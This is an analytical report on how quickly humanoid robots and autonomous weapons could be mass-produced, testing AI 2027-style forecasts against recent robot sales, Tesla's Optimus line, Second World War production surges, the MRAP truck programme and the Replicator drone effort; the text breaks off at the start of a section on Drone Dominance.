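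Forecasters expect this growth to slow. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year, or a doubling every twelve and a half months. This is an ordinary commercial forecast that assumes no demand shock, and it happens to match the present ceiling for reducers. But recent forecasts have sometimes been too low. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 for the whole year. If China has about 95% of the market, its sales had passed that figure by the end of September.

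Denain and Rivière's caution about customers still applies. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and training-data collection accounted for more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of the year, while manufacturing made up 13% and warehouses 5%. TechNode reports that more than 70% were for industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" could include robots hired out to perform at events. Most of this growth has therefore come without the broadly useful robot that the study's demand shock depends on.

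Figures from individual companies can also make growth look faster than it is. The largest manufacturer, AGIBOT (2026), announced its 10,000th humanoid on 30 March, and its running total had reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The total doubled in about six months, but monthly shipments hardly changed. AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of the year, or about 1,600 a month. If the market shares that ПРАЙМ gives are for the third quarter, it shipped about 1,500 a month in that quarter.

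On the same assumption, more than half of the industry's growth came from one competitor, UBTECH. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter. Because the trend depends so much on one company's new orders, growth could easily speed up or slow down.

Figure raised production at its factory from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Running nonstop at that rate, the factory would make almost 8,800 robots a year, but when Figure announced the increase, it had delivered only a little over 350 of that model.

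### A car plant that switched to robots

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is a real test of how quickly a car plant can switch to making humanoid robots. The City of Fremont's *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) confirmed that Tesla chose the plant in January 2026 to build Optimus in place of two car models. Car production on those lines ended in early May. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that the plant was making several hundred robots a week by August, up from a few dozen in the spring.

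Some of the August robots may have come from older pilot equipment, since Tesla did not announce the start of production on the new line until 21 October. The conversion therefore took between three and five and a half months, less than the six to ten that Denain and Rivière allow. Tesla's human managers converted the line at about the speed that *AI 2027* assumes for superintelligent management.

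But the plant is still far from full production. According to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026), the new line is supposed to make a million robots a year, and chief executive Elon Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. That would be at least 17 months after the last cars left the line. Several hundred a week is only a few percent of the planned rate. Musk's forecasts have been too optimistic before. In January 2025 he promised 10,000 robots that year, according to Electrek, but Fortune cites an estimate that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most.

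Parts explain much of the delay. Musk told investors that Optimus has no existing supply chain, so Tesla has had to create one or make parts itself. If each robot used six planetary reducers, building a million robots a year would take six million reducers, twice the world's present output, though Tesla's design may use a different mix. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports Musk's warning that the weakest link in the supply chain will determine output. Tesla's third-quarter report gave no production figure.

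The hands are the hardest part to build. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that they break easily and that some suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes. Most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing and training, so the company has little reason yet to make them by the million. Lambert also reports that Musk has put off customer deliveries until late 2027 because of problems with hands, durability and AI.

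A superintelligence would probably solve the AI problem and could design a better hand much sooner. It would have more trouble speeding up the durability tests. Engineers can run a hand day and night under heavy loads to wear it out faster, but if it fails after six weeks they have to change the design, make new parts and start the test again.

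## Wartime production surges as a yardstick

Forecasters usually look to wars for evidence of how fast whole industries can grow. Both *AI 2027* and Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* argue that car plants could make robots, citing American car makers' switch to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of 135 billion kilograms. If converted plants produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make more than 800 million robots a year. Denain and Rivière use a wider set of surges and get a far lower figure of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year, three years after demand jumps.

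### Six surges

For each case, Denain and Rivière compare the growth of annual output before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
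| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

A yearly multiplier *m* gives a doubling time of *d* years, where *m*^*d* = 2, so *d* = ln 2/ln *m*. For fighters after the shock, this is 0.693/1.030 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Before the shock, it was 0.693/0.223, or just over three years.

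A multiplier can look impressive because production started very low. Synthetic rubber has the highest multiplier in the table, but the industry still took four years to build, even with heavy government funding.

The fighter multiplier may be too high. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, gives American output as 4,416 fighters in 1941 and 23,988 in 1943, a multiplier of 2.3 a year. Its figure for 1940 covers only July to December. Treating that half-year as a whole year would give 2.7 a year from 1940 to 1943, close to the 2.8 in the table, though Denain and Rivière may have used other data. Over three years, output would grow 12-fold at 2.3 a year and 22-fold at 2.8.

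### From tanks to humanoids

Denain and Rivière start from the 200,000 humanoids a year they expect at the end of 2027, with output by then doubling every nine months. That is a multiplier of 2^(12/9), or 2.52. In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applied to 2.52, those factors give new multipliers of about 3.5 and 5.5. Three years later, annual output is

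200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million, or

200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million.

Their range is roughly 10 to 30 million. Even without a shock, output that doubled every nine months would reach 3.2 million.

This method uses the acceleration from each war rather than the growth rate, which makes a large difference. Even at the low end, humanoid production grows faster than American fighter production did, and at the high end it grows faster than anything in the table. If humanoid production grew at the wartime rates instead, output at the end of 2030 would be 1.4 million a year at the Soviet tank rate, 4.4 million at the fighter rate and 18 million at the American tank rate.

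Using the acceleration has some merit, because a young industry that is already growing fast might grow even faster with unlimited money. But humanoid makers are growing fast partly because investors are already betting on a boom. A demand shock would bring more of that investment, so multiplying current growth by the effect of the shock probably counts some of the growth twice.

The result also depends on which cases count as comparable. The drone row's factor of 1.2 would give about 5 million humanoids a year, and the factor for rubber would give more than 300 million.

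The estimate from parts and factories, 5 to 10 million a year, is lower mainly because it allows time to build the factories, whereas the wartime calculation speeds up production from the first day. Taking off a year for construction leaves two years of growth, which at the same multipliers would give only about 2.5 to 6 million a year. The supply of precision gears is a further limit that none of the multipliers account for. But wartime governments also had to wait for factories, so the historical multipliers may already include some of that delay, and taking off a full year could be too much.

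### How long the car makers took

American aircraft production shows what lies behind one of these multipliers. The figures come from *The Production Record*.

| Year | Military aircraft | Weight of airframes (million pounds) | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | 25 | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 313 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 2,576 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 9,485 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 16,045 |

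In 1944 the United States built almost twice as many planes as the 50,000 a year President Roosevelt had called for. Critics had ridiculed his target as a fantasy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Heavy bombers are the best precedent for the top of Denain and Rivière's range. That figure, 33 million humanoids, would be a 165-fold rise in three years. Output of heavy bombers, which are very complicated machines, rose 155-fold between 1940 and 1943. But bomber production started from 61 planes a year, while humanoid production would start from 200,000 robots a year. Engineers had also begun designing the B-17 in 1934 and the B-24 in 1938.

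Output of combat planes roughly tripled in 1941 and grew by a smaller multiple each year after that, rising 25-fold over four years. Some forecasters remember this growth as faster than it was. A commenter on the version of *How quickly could robots scale up* posted to the forum LessWrong guessed that production had risen tenfold in a year or two and then doubled annually. On that basis, the commenter suggested that a country treating humanoid robots as the key to victory could go from making 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years, which would require tenfold growth every year.

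The same commenter thought that with superintelligence in charge, humanoid production might reach a billion a year within about a year. Wartime rates, sped up perhaps fivefold, would then be a lower bound. At five times the wartime pace, combat aircraft production would have grown 25-fold in under ten months. But going from 200,000 humanoids a year to a billion requires 5,000-fold growth, far more than a fivefold speedup of wartime rates would produce in that time.

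The wartime surge also took longer than the dates of America's war suggest, because preparations began well before the country joined. Britain and France started ordering American planes in 1938. The chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that their money brought peak production forward by as much as a year. In 1940 the American government began paying for new factories. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants, many of them newly enlarged, made most of the planes in the first year of the war.

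The history gives average times from the start of work to full production:

| Change | Months |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Aircraft plant switched to another type of plane | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Car engine factory converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expansion of a plant already in production | 21 |

A new assembly plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane and another 13 to reach full production. Converting an engine factory saved hardly any time, because making the special machinery took about as long as building a new plant. Before America joined the war, *Time* had expected car makers to reach quantity production in new plants in a year to 18 months. If superintelligence could convert factories five times faster, as *AI 2027* guesses, the 23 months would fall to under five.

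Car makers built more than half of America's wartime aircraft engines, but largely in new plants that the government paid for. In 1940 the Air Corps thought car factories had too little space and clearance for assembling planes. Mass conversion began only after the government stopped car production at the end of January 1942. By June, about two-thirds of the car industry's machine tools were doing war work. Five months is quick, but machines can start war work long before their factory reaches full output.

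Ford's huge bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was also new. The Air Corps planned it in the winter of 1940–41, and its first B-24 flew on 15 May 1942, according to Business Insider. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that the plant assembled only 56 complete aircraft that year. Ford's engineers had a lot to learn. Car workers could make a hole slightly too big and fit the part by hand, but this was unacceptable in an aluminium aircraft, as General Aviation News explains in *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). In September 1943 the Army's procurement staff proposed that the government take over the plant's management. Output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, about three and a half years after the Air Corps planned the plant.

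The constraints on aircraft production changed during the war. Machine tools were short from 1940 to 1942, followed by aluminium until the summer of 1943. Managers and engineers were also scarce, because the five largest airframe companies had grown from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943. Superhuman AI could supply the managers and engineers almost immediately. It could also speed up learning on the factory floor, which mattered a great deal during the war, when output by weight rose 45-fold while floor space rose perhaps 12-fold and the workforce 16-fold. But machine tools and aluminium would still have to come from other factories.

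The totals also include planes that were not ready for combat. To keep the assembly lines moving, the Army had factories make standard models and then sent many of them to separate centres for changes. The centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. In 1941 spare parts were so scarce that the Air Corps used about a fifth of its new planes for parts. A government that judged its managers by the number of robots delivered might easily repeat this mistake.

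### Drones without factories

Ukraine's drones are a much simpler product. A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. In *Becoming a Robot Superpower*, Decoux describes how militaries have adapted widely available consumer technology to make them. This is why Ukraine's workshops could make more than two million drones a year.

Drone production in workshops can grow with almost no construction lag. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people in a rented building finish 50 drones a day, 300 days a year. They would make 15,000 drones a year, and about 130 such workshops would make two million. Each new workshop adds output as soon as it has people, tools and parts, and a failure at one does not stop the others. Willow Run, by contrast, produced almost nothing until a very large and complicated system worked.

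The multiplier of 1.32 in the table does not fit this history. If output had grown at that rate for three years to reach two million, it would have started at about 870,000 a year, far too many for a few workshops. The row is probably closer to a count of all drones, including the consumer models that make up much of the world market. Total drone output has recently doubled every 33 months, a yearly multiplier of 1.29. Ukraine's production probably grew far faster, and its surge is better evidence for a rapid drone buildout than the table suggests.

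But the workshops could grow quickly only because others were already mass-producing the parts. RUSI, a British defence research institute, reports that China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot actuators, and has been tightening export controls on rare earths since 2025. Most drones in Ukraine also still need a human pilot, so the figure of two million drones overstates the production of autonomous weapons.

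### How similar is a robot buildout?

Spare capacity is one point in favour of the wartime comparison. Before the war, most American aircraft plants ran little more than one shift a day, so they could increase output without waiting for new buildings. The car companies insisted that they could convert only 10–15% of their machine tools, but two-thirds were doing war work by June 1942. Today's car makers might be just as pessimistic about robots. A reader of Todd's article objected that people would still want cars. The reply was that converting half the plants would yield half a billion robots a year.

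State direction helped as well. The government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants, and it could order car makers to stop making cars. Before Pearl Harbor it had much less control. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that manufacturers refused to sign contracts in the summer of 1940 because of a new limit on profits. Seven weeks after Congress had funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had ordered 33. High profits might have some of the same effect as state direction in a robot boom, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion expected initial margins of 90–99%.

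The wartime factories also had designs to build. By January 1941, engineers had started work on all twelve of the main combat planes listed in *The Production Record*. Designs begun before 1939, excluding the unusually delayed B-17, took about four and a quarter years to reach the 500th plane, and later ones took about three. The fastest, the P-51 fighter, took two.

Robots would have this advantage if better software alone made them useful, because factories could then make more of the bodies they already know how to build. The commenter who proposed tenfold growth took this view and argued that good robot hands probably already exist as expensive prototypes. But Tesla's trouble making durable hands suggests that some of the hardware still needs work. If so, some of the design work would come after the leap in AI and before any surge in production.

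Another participant suspected that a modern robot factory differs more from a car factory than a wartime aircraft factory did. The first commenter disagreed, since cars and robots both use batteries, motors, electronics and sensors, and Tesla makes both. They do share these types of parts, but a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. The person who made the 800-million estimate accepted that halving it to about 400 million would be reasonable to allow for this extra difficulty. That may cover the extra machine time but not the shortage of gears.

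### The surges that failed

Production rose in all six rows of the table. A government wondering what will happen if it demands robots also needs to know about the attempts that produced little, which are much harder to find because few production figures exist for them.

American aircraft production had at least one expensive failure. A Higgins Aircraft plant in New Orleans, built to make cargo planes, cost more than $23 million and produced two planes before the war ended. Such failures don't show up in national totals because other factories made up for them. A smaller country, or one that had relied on a single robot design, might have no other factories to make up for a failure.

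Comparing countries reduces the problem, since all the major powers desperately wanted aircraft. The table uses output figures from *The Production Record* for each country's fastest three years between 1939 and 1944.

| Country | Aircraft in 1939 | Aircraft in 1944 | Multiplier in fastest three years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,141 | 96,318 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Japan | 4,467 | 28,180 | 1.8 | 15 months |
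| Germany | 8,295 | 39,807 | 1.5 | 20 months |
| Britain | 7,940 | 26,461 | 1.4 | 23 months |

Starting from 200,000 a year, humanoid output would reach about 4.5 million a year after three years of growth at the American rate, 1.1 million at the Japanese rate and 700,000 at the German rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Germany and Britain, which started from higher output because they had begun rearming earlier. Counting aircraft also understates Britain's growth, because it was moving to heavier planes. Germany was moving to lighter ones, so its output by weight grew more slowly than the number of planes.

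The United States had the world's leading mass-production industry, and no enemy was bombing its factories. China, which already makes most robot parts, may be the country most like wartime America in robot production.

Selection can also make surges look slower than they could have been. American aircraft output grew only 12% in 1944, but the factories could have made more. The military was by then cutting its orders, and employment in Army aircraft plants fell by more than a fifth. Averages that include such years reflect how much a government wanted as well as how much its industry could produce, and a country that believed it needed robots to survive might not cut its orders so soon.

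## The MRAP vehicle: an urgent weapons programme measured

The production surges of the 1940s involved the whole American economy. The purchase of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan was a smaller and more recent surge, and almost every step of it has a known date. An MRAP is an armoured truck that sits high off the ground on a V-shaped hull, which deflects the blast of a buried bomb away from the crew. Marines in Iraq first asked for MRAPs two years before the programme was approved. Once it was, manufacturers delivered 10,000 within a year and a half.

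Improvised bombs caused about 75% of American casualties in the two wars, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The military's usual vehicle, the Humvee, has a flat bottom that takes the full force of an explosion from below, even with extra armour. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010) cites a casualty rate of 6% for MRAPs and 22% for armoured Humvees.

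### Two requests for the same vehicle

Accounts of the programme give different starting dates because commanders asked for the vehicle twice. On 17 February 2005, a Marine general in Iraq requested 1,169 MRAPs through the Marine Corps' own channel for urgent needs. That June, the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in the war zone with a factory-armoured model, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). Officials thought this was the quickest way to protect troops from the bombs and stopped processing the MRAP request in August, Stars and Stripes' *Probe Marine Corps officials abandoned urgent 2005 request for MRAPs* (2008) reports.

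The armoured Humvees did not protect their crews well enough. The commander in western Iraq asked for 185 MRAPs in May 2006 and 1,000 more in July, this time through a channel that serves all the armed forces. These requests led to the programme. Gayl's *MRAP Procurement Case Study* (2007) treats them as resubmissions of the earlier request.

The MRAP programme looks faster than it was if the wait is measured from the wrong request. The abstract of *The Study of the Rapid Acquisition Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle* (Bulkley and Davis, 2013) dates the first statement of need to February 2006 and puts the first fielding less than 18 months later. But the study's background chapter dates the need to February 2005, and its timeline has the first vehicles reaching Iraq in April 2007, 26 months after the 2005 request.

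| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marines in Iraq request 1,169 MRAPs |
| June–August 2005 | Marine Corps chooses armoured Humvees and drops the request |
| May and July 2006 | Commander in western Iraq requests 185, then 1,000 |
| November 2006 | Marine Corps orders 144 from one company without competition and invites bids for the rest |
| February 2007 | Navy approves production; first 10 vehicles arrive |
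| April 2007 | First vehicles from the programme reach Iraq |
| May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchase |
| October 2007 | Initial operational capability |
| February 2008 | Monthly deliveries peak at 1,428 |
| July 2008 | Military accepts its 10,000th MRAP |
| February 2009 | 10,000th MRAP enters service in Iraq |
| July 2009 | Total reaches 16,204 built and 13,848 fielded, for about $22.7 billion |

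### Counting the months

The next table gives the number of months from each possible starting point.

| Clock starts | First delivery | First fielded in Iraq | 10,000th accepted | 10,000th fielded in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request (February 2005) | 24 | 26 | 41 | 48 |
| Second request (May 2006) | 9 | 11 | 26 | 33 |
| First order (November 2006) | 3 | 5 | 20 | 27 |
| Production approved (February 2007) | 0 | 2 | 17 | 24 |
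| Top priority (May 2007) | Already delivered | Already fielded | 14 | 21 |

The first delivery took 24 months, and 21 of those passed before anyone placed an order. The wait for an order was a smaller share of the time needed to build a large force. The 10,000th vehicle took 41 months, about half of them before the first order. The last column overstates how long it took to move a finished vehicle to Iraq, because some of the first 10,000 went to Afghanistan or to test ranges.

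The government also spent some of the 20 months after the first order deciding how many vehicles it wanted. The approved number rose from 1,185 in late 2006 to 7,774 in May 2007 and 15,374 in September. Bulkley and Davis report 5,690 vehicles on order in July 2007 and 11,881 in December. The order for the 10,000th vehicle therefore came between those dates, and the vehicle followed 7 to 12 months later.

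Once large orders arrived, monthly deliveries rose from 64 in May 2007 to 1,428 the following February, according to GAO, doubling every two months. This growth was faster than in any of the wartime surges, but it started from almost nothing and lasted less than a year. Output then levelled off at 1,000 to 1,300 a month.

Manufacturers missed their monthly targets four times between May and December 2007, but they delivered 3,278 vehicles over those months, slightly more than the planned 3,209. The plan was far below what the military wanted. Including earlier deliveries, manufacturers had delivered 3,355 vehicles by the end of 2007, less than a quarter of the number approved in September.

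The programme was also small compared with the American car industry. At its peak, MRAP production equalled about 0.14% of car production by number, or roughly 1% by weight if an MRAP averaged 15 tons and a car two. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 700 times the MRAP peak. The programme is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a government can get the first ten million of something, though it is good evidence about the first ten thousand.

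### Why the first request stalled

The delay before the decision had little to do with technology. *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) reports that South African engineers developed the V-shaped hull between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, and that the Pentagon tested such vehicles in 2000. American bomb-disposal and route-clearance teams had used a few of them in Iraq since 2003. The Marine Corps had identified nine possible suppliers after seeing a draft of the 2005 request.

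The Pentagon knew about the threat from mines and improvised bombs before the insurgency began in 2003 but did not buy vehicles to meet it, according to an Inspector General's audit, parts of which the watchdog group POGO published.

Gansler and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reluctance. Military planners wanted a lighter force that could deploy quickly, but an MRAP weighs several times as much as a Humvee and is too heavy for 72% of the world's bridges. Many leaders expected the war to end soon, and the top commander in Iraq predicted large troop cuts by early 2006. Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who became a whistleblower, alleged that officials ignored the request because they wanted to protect the budget for a future light vehicle. That vehicle would not be ready before 2012.

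*MRAP Sheet* (2008), an article on the website Military.com, defends the Marine Corps on the grounds that hundreds of urgent requests were coming in, the system for handling them was new, and other commanders thought armoured Humvees balanced protection and mobility better. These are fair reasons to hesitate over a request for 1,169 heavy trucks, but weaker reasons for never formally answering it. The head of the Marine Corps later said he had not meant his Humvee decision to sideline the request.

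*MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) blames the process that decides what the military needs, and the organisations behind it, more than the system that buys equipment. A similar purchase supports this view. In December 2004, an American general ordered a search for better-armoured vehicles for the Iraqi army. The United States signed a contract for an MRAP-type truck, the Badger, in May 2006, and the first arrived 90 days later. The decision took 17 months and the first delivery another three, almost the same pattern as for America's own vehicles.

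The Badger order was for only about 600 vehicles of a design already in production. But it shows that American factories could supply this kind of vehicle within three months while the Marines' request was still stalled.

### What made production fast

Sullivan, GAO's director for weapons purchasing, told Congress in *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009) that the biggest difference from ordinary programmes was that existing technology could meet the requirements. The programme skipped development and started at the production stage. Bulkley and Davis estimate that this alone may have saved five to ten years.

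MRAPs reached initial operational capability eight months after the Navy approved production, while the large programmes in GAO's 2026 assessment took about 11 years from their start. The difference is mostly because engineers had done most of the MRAP's development decades earlier, and the Pentagon bought the result.

The Pentagon also set only minimum standards, for blast survival and driving, and left the design to manufacturers. This let them produce test vehicles within weeks.

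No company could make enough vehicles alone, so the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine and agreed to buy at least four test vehicles from each. One company failed to deliver its test vehicles on time, and others failed the tests. Five ended up with nearly all the orders. Oshkosh was an experienced maker of military trucks, and the Pentagon had considered it a safe choice. The Pentagon ordered 100 of its vehicles before testing was complete, but they failed. Navistar looked riskier because of its unusual bolted design, but it became the largest supplier. If officials had picked one company at the start, they could easily have picked the wrong one.

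Testing ran alongside production. It began in March 2007 and continued until mid-2008, and each phase required more protection and longer drives than the last. The Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing started and thousands more before it ended. Manufacturers kept staff at the test centre in Aberdeen, Maryland, so they could start changing their designs as soon as results came in.

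The factories delivered the trucks without radios, navigation equipment or bomb jammers. A Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, fitted these afterwards, so each manufacturer didn't have to accommodate every service's equipment. The work started slowly, with the first ten vehicles waiting an average of 14 days and then taking another 14 to finish. The centre eventually had to handle 27 main layouts. By the first week of March 2008, it was processing 276 vehicles in a week, at an average of under ten days each.

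Armour steel and tyres were the scarcest materials. In June 2007, Gates gave the programme a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before those of lower-rated programmes. The rating diverted steel from other weapons programmes without increasing the supply, and those programmes ran short. The Pentagon also spent $200 million on expanding the supply of special steel, bought some abroad, and paid the tyre maker Michelin $4 million for more moulds and equipment. Even so, deliveries fell 336 vehicles short of the target in January 2008 because two important manufacturers lacked parts.

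Money was never a constraint, and Congress often gave the programme more than officials asked for. Some manufacturers bought steel at their own risk before they had orders, and officials postponed paperwork. Production had already finished when Gansler's team interviewed the programme office, but the office was still completing the formal decision to begin full-rate production.

Sullivan warned that it is difficult to give many programmes top priority and nearly unlimited funds at once. If the robots, drones and missiles in *AI 2027* all had a DX rating, it would do little for them, because they would compete with each other for the same steel, motors and chips. A buildout on that scale would have to expand the supply of materials from the start.

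### What the speed cost

The $22.7 billion for 16,204 vehicles is about $1.4 million each. By July 2011 the military had bought 27,740 for about $44 billion, according to GAO's *Improved Cost Analysis and Better Oversight Needed over Army Nonstandard Equipment* (2011). Flying an MRAP to the war cost about $160,000, compared with $20,000 by ship. About half went by air. If that share held for all 13,848 vehicles fielded by July 2009, flying them instead of shipping them added nearly $1 billion.

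Using several manufacturers and changing the designs during production left the military with 35 to 40 variants. Mechanics had to learn different procedures and stock different parts. The original contracts provided one company technician for every ten vehicles, which would have meant 1,500 technicians for a fleet of 15,000. The Pentagon decided this was impractical and began training its own mechanics to work on several makes. This worked reasonably well, since 97% of the MRAPs in Iraq and 90% of those in Afghanistan were ready for use in November 2009. A robot army with dozens of variants would face the same problem, though robots that could repair each other would need much less training.

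Testing during production also meant that the Pentagon bought some vehicles that failed. Two companies delivered more than 100 vehicles that the military never fielded. The Pentagon transferred Oshkosh's rejected trucks to the Border Patrol and the FBI. Many of the vehicles that passed the tests needed changes after delivery, and their height made them prone to rolling over.

In 2011 the Army planned to keep 18,259 MRAPs after the emergency and to put 10,797 of them into storage at bases around the world. It did not yet know their lifetime cost and expected to finish an estimate by 2015.

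The heavy trucks performed poorly on Afghanistan's bad roads, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter version, the M-ATV, which gives a second measurement of the same process. The military asked companies for ideas in September 2008 and signed a contract with Oshkosh in June 2009. Deliveries began in October, and production reached 1,000 a month in December. Oshkosh took about six months from the contract to reach that rate, while the first programme took 13 months from its first order to pass it. The M-ATV had a single supplier, and the Pentagon already knew what it wanted, but choosing the design and the company still took nine months, longer than reaching full production.

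### What a very capable AI could shorten

If the Marine Corps had placed its first order one month after the request of February 2005, and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the 10,000th vehicle would have arrived 21 months after the request instead of 41. If AI had instead halved the time after the first order but not shortened the decision to order, the vehicle would have arrived after 31 months. With both changes, it would have arrived after 11 months.

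A capable AI could have read the hundreds of urgent requests in an afternoon, compared casualties by type of vehicle, and warned that the military would soon want 15,000 MRAPs. That would have dealt with the overload *MRAP Sheet* describes, but it might not have changed the decision. Officials already had a written request, a tested design and a list of suppliers, and they disagreed about how heavy a force they wanted and how long the war would last. AI advice would help most if leaders trusted it enough to overrule their own departments. It took casualties, pressure from Congress and the Defense Secretary's personal support to make the programme move this fast.

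Contracting offers a smaller saving. The Marine Corps invited bids in November 2006 and awarded the nine contracts in January 2007. AI could write and compare proposals in days, so it might have saved about two months.

Faster testing would have reduced the number of faulty trucks to fix later more than it sped up delivery, because production went ahead before the final results. The last phase required each test vehicle to drive 12,000 miles, which takes 20 days of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour, the speed the specification required on trails. The whole test programme took more than a year, partly because it included blast tests and the standards kept rising. Self-driving test vehicles and immediate analysis could have shortened the programme considerably.

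In March 2008, each vehicle spent ten days at the centre in Charleston, but installing the equipment took less than two of them. Most of the rest was waiting and other preparation. Many manufacturers delivered their vehicles at the end of the month, which created queues, until the programme office asked for weekly deliveries. An AI could have planned weekly deliveries from the start. That would have made each vehicle ready about a week earlier, a small part of the 20 months between the first order and the 10,000th acceptance.

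The MRAP programme gives almost no evidence about how much AI could speed up design, because the design was decades old. Its timings apply best to a drone or robot that already works and that a government suddenly wants in large numbers. If an existing production line can start filling the order, the first units might arrive in about three months and the 10,000th in under two years, or sooner with AI managing the work. For the insect-sized drones in *AI 2027*, a forecaster would have to add the time needed to invent them and make them reliable.

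Materials and transport would remain constraints. An AI could have predicted the shortage of armour steel as soon as the military knew how many vehicles it wanted, but steelmakers would still have had to expand their plants. By May 2008 the vehicles were arriving in Iraq faster than the receiving bases could process them, and only the largest cargo aircraft could carry an MRAP.

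## Attempts since 2023 to field autonomous weapons quickly

The MRAP was an old design that needed no new software. Autonomous weapons are closer to the machines in the forecasts, and the United States has tried twice since 2023 to buy them quickly. In the first attempt, Replicator, officials promised thousands of machines within two years and apparently delivered hundreds. In the second, Drone Dominance, companies delivered more than 13,000 small drones within 14 months of the program's launch, but these are simpler weapons, and most still need a human pilot.

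### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. The goal was to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles by fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months.

In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and Sherman, who was her speechwriter, describe the programme from the inside. Before the Pentagon buys a weapon, a regional command has to say what it needs, and several offices have to confirm the need and choose equipment to meet it. This usually takes one to two years, because each office waits for a memo from the one before. Hicks's team put the offices on the same secure call and had the first systems chosen by December 2023, four months after the programme was announced. The first machines reached troops in May 2024, and by August the first units had finished training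 on them.

These early steps were quick, but the numbers stayed low. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had run the programme at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said the team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by early summer 2025. Allen suggested that thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also gives a total in the hundreds, but it cites one former defence official who was probably Allen, so the best-known fact about Replicator may rest on a single remark. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

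When Hicks left office in January 2025, she said the programme was on track. She and Sherman now say they don't know whether it met the deadline. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) might have settled why the programme fell short, but the entire report is classified.

Late funding is a plausible cause. Replicator was supposed to cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late, so the first large sum, a little over $200 million, arrived in March 2024, seven months into the programme. Congress never passed a regular defence budget for 2025, so spending stayed largely frozen at the previous year's amounts. A separate law in July 2025 provided $500 million for what looks like the same purpose, less than two months before the deadline.

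Money can't have been the only problem by then. If thousands of machines were already on contract in early summer, they had funding, and manufacturers still had to build them. But a contract signed in spring left little time to build anything by August, so the late budgets may have caused the manufacturing delay too.

Supporters say Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys weapons, and there is some evidence for this. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. The next programme could draw on those companies and on the office that had managed them.

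### Drone Dominance

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to equip every squad with small one-way attack drones by the end of September 2026. Most are first-person-view drones like those Ukraine makes in workshops.

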